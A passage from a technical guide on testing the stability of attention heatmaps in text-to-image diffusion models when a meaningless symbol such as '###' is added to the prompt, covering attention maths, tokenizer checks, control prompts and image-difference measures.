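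The start token can't carry any meaning from the prompt, because it comes before every word in a causal encoder. Yi and colleagues confirmed this by filling all 77 positions with the start token's vector, which produced images unrelated to the prompt. A token that takes a lot of attention but contributes little content is called an attention sink. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes maps for the prompt "a puppy wearing a hat" that show the effect. The start token's map is bright over much of the image, while the maps for "puppy" and "hat" are dim and blurry.

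A dominant start token limits how far the softmax can change the word weights directly. If the start token contributes 90 to a sum of 100, its score is the same after the insertion, so the new sum can't fall below 90. That change in the sum can't raise any word's weight by more than 11%. If the symbol contributed as much as all the words, the end token and the padding together, and nothing else changed, the sum would be 110 and each word's weight would fall by 9%. A symbol with an ordinary score would have a much smaller effect. The published figures are averages, though, and the start token's share could be far lower in some heads and at some locations.

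An experiment by Yi and colleagues fits this estimate. They replaced each prompt's end-token keys with those of a different prompt and measured how much the distribution of attention weights changed at each location. The change was small compared with the distance between an ordinary distribution of weights and a uniform one. They also attributed the small change to the start token's dominance.

### Where the multiplier stops being exact

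The derivation needs unchanged queries and unchanged word keys. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, both conditions hold in the first cross-attention layer of the first denoising step if the symbol is at the end of the prompt. The queries are unchanged because both runs start from the same noise and the text has not yet influenced the image features. A tester can check the software by confirming that, in this layer, each word's new map equals the old map times $(1-c')/(1-c)$ at every location. If the symbol comes earlier in the prompt, some word keys change and the check fails for those words.

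Combining heads breaks the constant ratio between words, even when the derivation is exact within each head. Suppose one head gives "red" 0.10 and "car" 0.20 at some location and has a multiplier of 0.96, while another gives "red" 0.20 and "car" 0.10 and has a multiplier of 0.80. Both words total 0.30 without the symbol, but adding it reduces "red" to 0.256 and "car" to 0.272. DAAM's summed maps can therefore show "car" increasing relative to "red" purely because of the softmax.

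### How the change feeds back into the image

Each cross-attention layer outputs a weighted average of the tokens' values. The symbol adds its own value to this average and changes the weights on the words, end token and padding. The end token and padding also have new values. These changes alter the image features, so the next layer computes different queries from them.

At the end of the step, the guidance scale enlarges the difference. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combines the two as

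$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+w\,(\epsilon_{C}-\epsilon_{\varnothing}),$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the prediction without it, and $w$ is the guidance scale. At the first step, the two runs of a "###" test have the same latent and therefore the same $\epsilon_\varnothing$. The difference between their combined predictions is $w$ times the difference between their prompted ones. With a common setting of 7.5, a small effect of the symbol becomes seven and a half times larger before it reaches the latent. From the second step on, the two runs have different latents and their queries differ from the first layer.

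The best evidence that this feedback can move a word's heatmap comes from the end-token experiments by Yi and colleagues. For 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", they combined the words of one prompt with the end tokens of the other, including the copies used as padding. They also tried swapping only the keys or only the values. They used several measures of which prompt each image matched, including CLIPScore, which compares CLIP's features for the image and the text, and BLIP-VQA, which uses a question-answering model to check whether the described things are in the picture.

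| What the end tokens brought from the other prompt | CLIPScore with the words' prompt | CLIPScore with the end tokens' prompt | BLIP-VQA with the words' prompt | BLIP-VQA with the end tokens' prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Keys and values | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

With both swapped, the images matched the prompt the end tokens came from better than they matched the words actually in the prompt. Most of the effect came from the values, which a spatial heatmap doesn't show. In samples from these runs, the words' maps took on the shape of the object the end tokens introduced, although the words' own vectors hadn't changed. So a symbol at the end of the prompt could change the map for "hat" without changing the vector for "hat".

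Swapping in the end tokens of an unrelated prompt is a far bigger change than adding "###". The experiment shows that end tokens can affect the image, but not how much an inserted symbol would affect it through them. The number of end tokens also matters. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt so that fewer positions were left for end tokens, the images followed the words more closely. *Padding Tone* found that neutral padding had almost no effect in Stable Diffusion 2, but the two results need not conflict, because that model doesn't pad with copies of the end token and *Padding Tone* treated the end token as a special case.

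The earlier the change happens, the more of a summed heatmap it can affect. In 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yi and colleagues found that the word maps had recognisable shapes after about ten steps. When they switched the prompt off after 20 steps, the image's similarity to the normal one was 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.84 when they switched it off after ten. The prompt therefore has most of its effect early. If the symbol changes the layout in those steps, most of the maps that DAAM adds up will come from after the change.

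A small early difference doesn't always grow. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, a model that wraps the user's prompt in a chat template before encoding it. The template adds five tokens after the prompt that carry no content of their own. The researchers replaced these tokens' vectors with an average from 100 other prompts, which changed the model's first noise prediction by 1.8%. Across 40 test prompts, the finished images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals but a mean of only 0.93, because most images hardly changed and a few changed a lot. An inserted symbol could easily produce the same pattern, and an average over ten prompts would then depend heavily on whether they included a sensitive one.

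### Joint attention in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, which puts the text tokens and the image locations into one sequence and lets all of them attend to each other. *Padding Tone* gives the weights as

$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{txt}},Q_{\text{img}}][K_{\text{txt}},K_{\text{img}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

For an image location, the sum $Z$ now includes the scores of all other image locations as well as the text, so adding one text token has a smaller direct effect. In Qwen-Image, which also uses joint attention, Li and colleagues measured the weights on 553 short prompts averaging about eight tokens. Of the attention from image locations, 4.6% went to the prompt's own tokens, 19% to the five template tokens, and the rest to other image locations. That is about 0.6% for an average prompt token and 3.8% for an average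 template token. If an inserted symbol received one of these shares and no other score changed, the words would lose about 0.6% or 3.8% of their weight.

With joint attention, however, the other scores would change. Every block updates the text vectors using both the image and the rest of the text, whereas in Stable Diffusion 1.5 a word's text vector stays the same throughout the run. A word's key can therefore differ between the two runs from the second block on, and T5 may already have changed every text vector before the first block. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also use a CLIP summary of the whole prompt to adjust the features in every block, including the first. The multiplier therefore doesn't have to be exact in any layer, so the software check described above doesn't work.

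Joint attention also offers two heatmaps for each word. One shows how much attention each image location gives the word, as in DAAM. The other shows how much attention the word gives each image location. In the second kind, all the weights in a word's map are divided by the same sum, so if queries and keys stay fixed, an extra token changes the map's overall brightness but not its shape. This would suit a "###" test, but *Seg4Diff* (2025), a study of attention in Stable Diffusion 3, found that these maps tend to cover only part of an object, while the first kind gives more complete outlines.

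*Seg4Diff* also found that the maps differ greatly between blocks. In Stable Diffusion 3, the ninth block gave the most accurate outlines. Blurring its image-to-text attention produced pictures that no longer matched the prompt, while blurring most other blocks had minor effects. In FLUX, blocks 12 and 17 stood out. A map that adds up all the blocks may therefore mix a few informative ones with many that reveal little about the word, so a tester should report which blocks the map includes.

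### Meaningless tokens in joint attention

Tokens without meaning can take on a role in these models that they don't have in Stable Diffusion 2. *Padding Tone* repeated its replacement experiment inside FLUX, swapping in neutral vectors before every attention block and at every step. Images made with only the padding from the real run had a similarity of 0.72 to the normal ones, compared with 0.91 for only the words and 0.46 when every text vector was neutral. The padding carried almost nothing when it left the text encoder, so it must have picked up information about the picture during denoising. In the examples, the padding mostly preserved visual qualities such as a cosy style, while the words preserved the subject.

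Template tokens in Qwen-Image gain information in a similar way. Li and colleagues traced this information through the network and concluded that the prompt's meaning enters the image features in the first block and passes from them to the template tokens in the second. Later blocks use the template tokens more than the words themselves.

Padding can produce clear spatial maps even when the prompt is empty. *Seg4Diff* ran Stable Diffusion 3 with an empty prompt, T5 switched off and 77 text positions, and examined the map for each position. Different padding positions lined up with different objects or parts of objects. When used to divide photographs into regions, these maps scored higher than DiffCut, a method designed for that task, on three of six datasets. On COCO-Object, for example, the average overlap with the correct regions was 38.5%, against 32.0% for DiffCut. The scoring matched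 each correct region with the best available map, so it doesn't show that the model could identify what any region was.

A neat outline in the map for "###" would therefore be weak evidence that the symbol means something to the model, because a padding token in the same place might have produced one too. In models with cross-attention, a meaningful vector can also have a vague map. *Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception* (2023) fed a diffusion model the end-token vectors for object names such as "cat" and "horse" and got diffuse maps, even though those vectors summarise the name.

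FLUX.1 also lacks the stable start token. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, looked for the token that received the most attention in each of the model's heads. It was at the first position in only 0.3% of heads, at text position 7 in 13%, and at the last of the 512 text positions in 6%. In some heads, it was in a corner of the image. These positions also shifted during denoising. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a tester can rely on most of the softmax sum staying the same when the symbol is added. With FLUX, the largest scores may belong to tokens whose vectors the symbol has changed, and a symbol at the start of the prompt also moves a different token into position 7.

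### Direct measurements

No published work appears to measure how a spatial heatmap changes when a meaningless symbol is added to the prompt. The closest is *FairQueue* (2024), a study of prompts that steer attributes such as smiling or grey hair. It uses DAAM-style maps to compare ordinary prompts with prompts that contain specially trained tokens, and one of the ordinary prompts has the same number of attribute tokens as the trained version. *FairQueue* notes that a token's map depends on the other tokens in the prompt. But its added tokens are trained to change the image, so the size of the differences is weak evidence of how much a meaningless symbol such as "###" would change a map.

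Styborski and colleagues argue that cross-attention maps can't isolate the effect of one token, because the text encoder has already mixed the tokens together. Their alternative replaces a token's input vector with a random one from the encoder's vocabulary, runs the encoder again, and maps how much the predicted noise changes at each location, with the latent held fixed. Applied to "###", this would show where swapping the symbol for other tokens changes the model's prediction within a single step. It wouldn't capture the effect that builds up in the latent across steps, which takes two complete runs to measure.

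## Choose the symbol, its position and the comparison prompts

The model may have learned something from "###" even though the symbol means nothing to a reader. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on captions from the web, where "#" marks hashtags and item numbers. The tokenizer can also split a symbol into several tokens, or split the text next to it differently. Before using a symbol to judge a heatmap, a tester should check that it is inert, meaning that it affects the image no more than any extra token would.

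### Count the tokens

CLIP's tokenizer follows fixed rules, which Deno's *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port* reproduces in a short public script. The tokenizer converts the text to lower case and splits it into runs of neighbouring letters, runs of neighbouring symbols, and single digits. Within each run, it starts with single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pairs, following a ranked list of 48,894 merges, until no listed pair remains. For example, "Hello" becomes one token and "magnificently" becomes two.

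A single "#" is always one token because it has no adjacent character to merge with, while "###" could become one, two or three tokens. The token numbers below follow from Deno's code. The same character has a different number when it ends a run.

| Added text | Number of tokens | Token numbers if nothing merges |
|---|---|---|
| # | 1 | 258 |
| ### | 1 to 3 | 2, 2, 258 |
| \*\*\* | 1 to 3 | 9, 9, 265 |
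| ... | 1 to 3 | 13, 13, 269 |
| # # # | 3 | 258, 258, 258 |
| x7q2 | 4 | 343, 278, 336, 273 |

Loading CLIP's tokenizer and running it on a string takes two lines of code in Keras, a machine-learning library. A tester can also search for the string in OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14 / vocab.json*, the vocabulary of the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. If "###" is a single token, that is convenient but slightly suspicious, because tokenizers of this kind learn their merges from frequent strings, so "###" was probably common in the text used to build the vocabulary.

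CLIP's tokenizer always separates letters from symbols, so "clock###" and "clock ###" give the same tokens. But in "clock.###" the full stop and the symbols form one run, where they may merge. A random string of letters typed directly after "clock" would also change the tokens for "clock" itself. Leaving a space before the added string and dropping any final full stop avoids both problems.

Some software deletes the symbol before the model receives it. Documentation on Mintlify for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, lists a "canonicalize" setting that removes punctuation. With this setting, "###" would presumably disappear, and the test would show perfect stability because it was comparing a prompt with itself. Different versions of the tokenizer can also produce different results. In a bug report on Lightrun, OpenAI's version and the torchtext library's version return different numbers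 for the same string of unusual characters. The safest check is to print the tokens from the exact software that will generate the images.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX need a second check because they also use T5, which has its own tokenizer, SentencePiece. SentencePiece treats spaces as part of the text and can include one in a token, so the token counts for CLIP don't apply. It replaces any character missing from T5's vocabulary with a generic "unknown" token. Two different unusual symbols could therefore become the same token, which would ruin a comparison between them.

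### Small changes can alter the image

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how often changes to a prompt made the main object disappear or become unrecognisable. The study used a short prompt ("A photo of" and the object's name) and a long description for each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program then added or replaced words but kept the object's name. A change counted as a success if a CLIP classifier no longer recognised the object in the image.

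Changes found by an automated search succeeded for 91.1% of the short prompts and 81.2% of the long ones. Random changes are closer to the "###" test, since a tester doesn't pick the symbol for its power to disrupt. They succeeded for 79.2% of short prompts and 41.4% of long ones. These rates are too high as estimates for "###", because the changes involved real words that could bring in new objects. Du and colleagues also give no failure rate for the unchanged prompts, so some "successes" may involve objects that the model draws badly even without a change.

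One of their examples shows that added text can change the image without changing how the original words are encoded. They encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and joined the two sets of vectors. The resulting picture contained a peafowl and almost no mountain. The peafowl must have displaced the mountain during image generation, since neither prompt could affect the other's encoding.

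Changes to single characters come closer to testing meaningless text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) altered captions from MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, by adding, deleting or replacing up to four characters. They searched for the changes that moved CLIP's vector for the caption furthest. They measured how well images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 matched the original captions, using CLIPScore multiplied by 100. They repeated the experiment with a robust encoder, which they had trained to give an altered caption nearly the same vector as the original.

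| Characters changed | Match with the ordinary encoder | Match with the robust encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 |

In one case, the search turned "grizzly" into "griezly" and "grass" into "g?rass", and the model drew a footballer instead of a bear. "Griezly" isn't a word, but it starts like the surname of the French footballer Antoine Griezmann, which may be why. A made-up string can have associations that nobody intended, so random letters aren't automatically safer than "###".

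A character can also look familiar but be new to the model. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*, a copy of OpenAI's code, breaks text into bytes, the units in which computers store characters. If someone pastes "clock" with a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin one, the word looks the same but contains different bytes, so the tokenizer can't produce the usual token for "clock". Printing the tokens of both prompts catches this too.

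These results are weak evidence of how much "###" would change an image. Adding a space and "###" changes four characters, but the drop from 31.50 to 17.42 comes from the worst four changes a search could find. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also accepted a change only if it left the caption with fewer recognised English words, because unrestricted changes produced new meanings, such as "beer" for "bear" or "shop" for "stop". Every change in the table therefore broke at least one word. A separate symbol at the end of a prompt breaks no words, so it would have failed their rule and is probably much less disruptive.

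### Check the symbol's effect on images

One simple check is to generate images from the symbol alone and from an empty prompt, using the same twenty or so seeds. If "#" often produces lettering or posters and the empty prompt doesn't, the symbol isn't meaningless to the model. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it is meaningless, because a symbol could have no effect alone and still modify a neighbouring word.

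The more useful check is to add the symbol to a few dozen ordinary prompts and measure how much the images change. It is reasonable to treat the symbol as inert enough for the test if it changes the images no more than a function word such as "is" does. The largest changes matter as well as the average, since a symbol could leave most images unchanged and transform a few. These prompts should not appear in the heatmap test, because a tester who tries ten symbols and keeps the one with the smallest effect would then partly be selecting for a good result.

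Comparing text vectors is quicker but can't replace looking at images. In the one-character experiment, the robust encoder raised the similarity between the vectors for the original and altered captions from 0.56 to 0.87, but the match between image and caption rose only from 27.53 to 27.96. This may be partly because each of these vectors summarises a whole caption, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the separate vectors of all 77 tokens.

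If no symbol passes, the test can still go ahead, but the tester can no longer assume that a changed heatmap is a mistake.

### Position, number of symbols and prompt length

It is best to test the symbol at the end of the prompt first, because there it leaves CLIP's vectors for the words unchanged. A symbol at the beginning is a tougher test because it can change all of those vectors. In the middle, "a red car # beside a white clock" is a fairer choice than "a red # car", which separates a colour from its object.

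No position is safest for every prompt. When Du and colleagues replaced a word before "clogs" with "pistol", the image showed a pistol, but when they replaced a word after "clogs", the clogs remained. For some other objects, the pattern was reversed. The experiment used real words in different parts of a sentence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of position. The results are still a good reason to report each position separately instead of averaging them.

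Adding one token makes the result easier to interpret than adding several, because it rules out the number of tokens as the cause of the change. A second experiment with one, two, four and eight copies of "#", separated by spaces, can also be useful. If the heatmap changes steadily as copies are added, the number of tokens is probably responsible, but if the first copy causes nearly all the change, the tester should suspect something about the symbol itself. Adding many symbols also leaves Stable Diffusion 1.5 with fewer end tokens, which can change the image on its own.

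Short prompts should make instability easier to detect. That would fit the gap between 79.2% and 41.4% for random changes, although those changes also altered the short prompts more (the similarity between the original and changed text was 0.69 for short prompts and 0.94 for long ones). A tester making claims about ordinary use should include long prompts too, since a heatmap could look stable on them only because one symbol is a small part of the text.

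### The comparison prompts

Suppose the map for "clock" changes when a tester adds "#". The cause could be random variation, the symbol's associations, the extra token, or a heatmap that changes with almost any edit. A small set of prompts can separate most of these explanations. For "a red car beside a white clock", the set is:

| Prompt | Change | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| a red car beside a white clock | None (run twice) | Variation from the software or the explanation method |
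| a red car beside a white clock # | Symbol at the end | This is the test itself |
| a red car beside a white clock \* | Second symbol at the end | An effect peculiar to "#" |
| a red car # beside a white clock | Symbol in the middle | An effect that occurs only at the end |
| a red car is beside a white clock | Function word in the middle | An effect that only symbols have |
| a red car beside a white clock tower | Meaningful word at the end | A heatmap that hardly ever changes |

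All runs should use the same seed and settings. The tester should also confirm that "is" and "tower" are single tokens, like the symbols. For SMILE, the repeated run should draw a new set of shortened prompts, so that the comparison includes the variation caused by drawing different prompts.

If "#" changes the map and "\*" does not, the likely cause is something the model learned about "#". If both change it by a similar amount, the more likely cause is the presence of an extra token. Comparing the two prompts with an addition after "car" then shows whether a symbol changes the map more than an ordinary word in the same place. If "is" changes the map just as much, the heatmap is sensitive to small additions in general, not specifically to symbols.

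"Tower" should have a visible effect. A clock on a tower is usually part of a much larger object, so the map for "clock" should move or change shape, while the map for "car" may change less. Like "#", "tower" comes after "clock", so it can't alter the vector CLIP produces for "clock". Both additions can therefore affect the map only through the same routes. Du and colleagues give a real example of a heatmap changing for a good reason. When they added "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat", the animal became a baseball bat, and the DAAM map for "bat" highlighted the stick-like object.

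Without a prompt like this, a method that returned the same heatmap every time could pass the test, because adding "#" would never change its output. The "tower" prompt would also show whether a score only counts words, since such a score would be the same for "#" and "tower".

A convincing result for the map of "clock" might look like these invented similarity scores, where 1 means no change: 1.00 for the repeated run, 0.97 for "#", 0.96 for "\*" and 0.70 for "tower". If "tower" also scored 0.96, the high score for "#" would mean very little.

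A single meaningful word may be a poor choice for a particular model. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one concept in a prompt at a time and checked whether the image still matched the text. Google's Imagen 4 did worse when they added unrelated or conflicting settings, and OpenAI's GPT-Image did worse when they removed important relations or actions. A second meaningful prompt, such as "a red car beside a white clock underwater", would therefore be sensible. Adding a word also gives a cleaner comparison than replacing one, because every original word stays in the prompt.

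The basic set takes seven runs per seed, so ten seeds require 70 images for DAAM. SMILE is much slower. A similar set for one editing instruction would take about 70 minutes at the published speed for Instruct-Pix2Pix, with 30 shortened instructions per explanation.

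## Separate a changed explanation from a changed image

If adding "###" to "monkey with hat walking" moves the monkey to the left of the picture, an accurate heatmap for "hat" has to move too. A tester who compares only the two heatmaps would mistake that movement for instability. The test therefore has to either measure the change in the image or prevent it.

Research on explaining classifiers often tests whether an explanation is stable only when the model's behaviour has stayed about the same. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition of stability that covers only minor changes to "unimportant features" of the input. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) looks only at cases where the model is robust to a change and the explanation is not. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*,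 argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. With a classifier, a tester can at least check whether the predicted label stayed the same, but an image model gives no label, and its picture can change by any amount.

### Why the same seed is not enough

A shared seed fixes only the starting noise, so the picture can still change with the prompt, as the lemon cake did in Hertz and colleagues' experiment. They note that adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape too.

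Their remedy, Prompt-to-Prompt, runs both prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step, it copies attention maps from the original run into the altered one. If the altered prompt has extra tokens, it copies only the maps for the tokens that both prompts share:

$$\hat M_{i,j}=\begin{cases}M^*_{i,j} & \text{if token } j \text{ is new}\\ M_{i,A(j)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$M$ and $M^*$ hold the weights from the original and altered runs, $i$ is an image location, and $A(j)$ is the original token that matches token $j$. In the prompt "monkey with hat walking ###", "hat" keeps its original map and "###" gets a new one. The user can stop copying after a chosen step, because the layout forms early and copying at every step can constrain the new image too much.

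Prompt-to-Prompt helps preserve an image, but it can't directly test a heatmap. The map for "hat" would match in both runs because the software copies it. A tester could record $M^*$ before the software overwrites it, but the altered prompt's values would still affect the latent, so the image could drift.

### Free run

The simplest design adds a measurement of the image to the basic test:

1. Run both prompts with the same seed and make the heatmaps.
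2. Measure how much the image changed.
3. Measure how much the heatmap changed for each shared word.
4. Repeat with at least ten seeds and plot the heatmap change against the image change.

This shows what a user would see after adding the symbol. It requires one extra image per seed for DAAM, or one extra explanation for SMILE. It also works on commercial systems that output only images, if the heatmap method also works on them and users can fix the seed.

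The clearest sign of instability is a heatmap that changes a lot while the image barely changes. If both change a lot, the heatmap may have moved with the hat or shifted somewhere irrelevant. To find out, the tester can outline the hat in both images and check how well each heatmap covers the hat in its image. If coverage is 80% before the symbol is added and 78% after, the heatmap probably moved with the hat.

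A free run can't show how much of the heatmap change came directly from the prompt and how much came through the new image. Keeping only the seeds with nearly identical images reduces this problem, but it removes the cases where the symbol changed the image most. Testers who do this should report how many seeds they left out.

### Replay

Replay prevents the image from drifting by giving both prompts the same latents:

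1. Run the original prompt and save the latent at the start of every step.
2. Load the first saved latent and run the denoising network on it with the altered prompt.
3. Record the attention weights and discard the predicted noise.
4. Load the next saved latent and repeat until the last step.
5. Combine the recorded weights into a heatmap and compare it with the original.

Any remaining difference comes from the new token vectors, the larger softmax sum, or changes that pass from layer to layer within a step. Replay and free run should give identical maps at the first step, which is a useful check on the software.

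Saving the latents from a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about 1.6 megabytes at two bytes per number. Replaying the run needs roughly half the computation of a normal run, because it can skip the empty-prompt prediction that guidance requires.

Together with a free run, replay can divide the heatmap change into two parts. Let $H(p,z)$ be the heatmap for prompt $p$ on a set of latents $z$, with $A$ for the original prompt and $B$ for the altered one. Then

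$$H(B,z_B)-H(A,z_A)=\underbrace{H(B,z_A)-H(A,z_A)}_{\text{prompt, same latents}}+\underbrace{H(B,z_B)-H(B,z_A)}_{\text{latents, same prompt}}.$$

Suppose the heat at one pixel falls from 0.30 to 0.12 in the free run, but only to 0.28 in the replay. The prompt directly accounts for 0.02 of the fall and the changed latents for 0.16, so most of the change came through the image. The tester can also save the altered prompt's latents and replay the original prompt on them. If this gives a very different split, the two effects depend on each other and neither split is reliable. The equation applies to the values at each pixel, not to an overall distance between heatmaps.

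The main weakness of replay is that the altered prompt might never have produced the saved latents. After about ten steps, those latents already contain a recognisable monkey and hat, so the attention for "hat" will probably fall on that hat with either prompt. This makes heatmaps look more stable than they are in normal use. Reporting the first ten steps separately helps, as does replaying the "clock tower" prompt to check that a meaningful word still changes the map.

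An input can also change a model's output simply because it is unusual. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted random pixels in photographs, blurred them or replaced them with an average colour. Image classifiers changed their predictions even when most of the content was still visible. Replay is probably less disruptive because it pairs an ordinary latent with a slightly different prompt, but the mismatch grows as the prompt changes more.

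### Partial replacement

Partial replacement tests which of the new token vectors cause the effect. The tester encodes both prompts, combines some vectors from each, and generates an image from the mixture with the same seed. With CLIP and "###" at the end of "monkey with hat walking", the word vectors don't change, so there are only two parts to swap:

| Version | Sixth position | The 71 later positions |
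|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | End token | From the original prompt |
| Symbol only | "###" | From the original prompt |
| End and padding only | End token from the original prompt | From the altered prompt |
| Altered prompt | "###" | From the altered prompt |

If the symbol-only version reproduces most of the heatmap change, the symbol acts mainly through its own key and value. If the end-and-padding version reproduces most of it, the symbol acts mainly by changing the end and padding vectors in the text encoder. The design requires two extra images per seed.

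A symbol at the start of the prompt also changes the word vectors. This adds a third part, which makes eight combinations, including the two ordinary prompts. The tester has to match the vectors by word instead of by position.

The published evidence disagrees about which vectors matter most. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, swapped single word vectors to replace a dog with a cat while keeping the background. They also combined the word vectors of one prompt with the padding of another to change an image's style. They concluded that the words matter more than the padding. Yi and colleagues found that the end tokens dominate, and they checked this by replacing either the words or the end tokens with zeros or random noise:

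| Vectors kept | Replacement for the rest | CLIPScore with the prompt | BLIP-VQA with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and end tokens | None | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Words | Zeros | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Words | Random noise | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| End tokens | Zeros | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| End tokens | Random noise | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The disagreement may come from how many vectors each group removed. Yu and colleagues compared masking the words with masking an equal number of padding vectors, which leaves most of a short prompt's padding in place. Yi and colleagues replaced all the end tokens, including the copies that serve as padding. Adding "###" to the end of a prompt also changes all of them, so Yi and colleagues' experiment is more relevant here.

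The table also shows that the score depends on the choice of replacement. When only the words are kept, the BLIP-VQA score is 0.54 if the rest is replaced with zeros and 0.36 if it is replaced with noise. Vectors from the two real prompts are safer replacements because they stay close to what the model normally receives. But the text encoder would never produce these mixtures itself, and the separate effects may not add up to the full effect.

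The tester can also limit the replacement to certain steps. When Yi and colleagues swapped in another prompt's end tokens for only the first few of 50 steps, the image still matched that prompt almost as well as with a full swap. If using the altered vectors for just the first five steps reproduces the heatmap change, the symbol probably acts by changing the early layout.

The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX change during denoising, so the tester would have to run both prompts in parallel and repeat the replacement before every attention block, as *Padding Tone* did.

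### Measure the change in the image

The simplest measure is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images. Researchers often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for more similar images:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(I_i-I'_i)^2,\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

Here $I_i$ and $I'_i$ are matching pixel values between 0 and 255, and $N$ is the number of values. A PSNR of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of about 26 per value, and 40 decibels to about 2.6. Pixel differences show whether two images are identical, but they can exaggerate harmless changes. If a striped shirt moves sideways by one stripe, it looks almost the same, but many pixels change from black to white.

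LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is closer to human judgement. It passes both images through a vision network and compares the features at matching locations:

$$d(I,I')=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_\ell\odot\left(y^{\ell}_{hw}-y'^{\,\ell}_{hw}\right)\right\|^2.$$

The $y$ terms are the normalised features in layer $\ell$, $H_\ell$ and $W_\ell$ are that layer's height and width, and $w_\ell$ contains weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A value of zero means the features match.

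A DINOv2 distance usually compares one feature vector per image, for example as one minus their cosine similarity. It mostly reflects what the image contains, so it may hardly change if the monkey moves from left to right. Position matters for spatial heatmaps, so this distance is a poor choice for them on its own. LPIPS or a comparison of DINOv2 features at matching locations would be better. The whole-image distance is more suitable for SMILE, which calculates its word weights from DINOv2 features.

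### Measure the noise floor

For word-weight heatmaps, the tester should explain the unchanged prompt several times, drawing new shortened prompts each time. If each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between independent repeats, and the tester averages $R$ explanations of each prompt, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}.$$

If the spread is 0.127, as reported for Instruct-Pix2Pix, ten explanations of each prompt give a standard error of 0.057. A change of less than about 0.11 in a word's weight would then be hard to tell from noise. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take about 52 explanations of each prompt, or 17 hours of editing with 30 perturbations per explanation.

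For a short instruction, it is much faster to generate the edit for every combination of words once, with a fixed seed, and then draw as many samples as needed from the saved edits. Comparing the two prompts on the same combinations shows whether the symbol changed the edits, but it doesn't show how much the weights would vary for a user who runs SMILE once.

Repeating a run with the same seed gives practically the same spatial heatmap, so even a trivial change from adding "###" exceeds the variation between runs. Comparing the original prompt's maps across different seeds gives a larger reference value, partly because a new seed also moves the objects. If "###" changes the map as much as a new seed does, either the map is clearly unstable or the image has changed completely. A smaller change is weak evidence of stability.

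A slightly altered starting latent gives a more useful reference. In *Conditioning Matters*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to latents in FLUX and measured how much the direction of the model's predictions changed. A tester could add similar noise to the starting latent, leave the prompt alone and measure the change in the heatmap. Most objects should stay in place, so this shows how the map responds to a tiny change unrelated to the text. The noise level is arbitrary, so several values are worth trying.

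The tester also needs several seeds for each prompt, because an average can hide large differences between seeds. In *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) tested 700 prompts with the same ten seeds in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tried to recover each image's starting noise and regenerate the image from it. For each prompt, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the PSNR, which measures how closely the regenerated image matches the original. Some prompts nearly always worked, some nearly always failed and others depended on the seed. For "a plant against a wall", one seed gave 8.62 decibels and another gave 64.50. No seed was good or bad for prompts in general, as the ten seeds' averages ranged only from 38.90 to 44.25. A "###" test could use the same combination of prompts and seeds, but measure the change in the heatmap instead of PSNR.

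### Stability ratios

A stability ratio divides the change in an explanation by the change in something else, so that a large change in the explanation counts for less when the model's behaviour also changed. Agarwal and colleagues define three of them for classifiers, all with the form

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|_p}{\max(D,\epsilon_{\min})}.$$

Here $e_x$ is the explanation for input $x$, $e_{x'}$ is the explanation for a slightly altered input $x'$ with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A higher ratio means a less stable explanation. The three versions differ in $D$:

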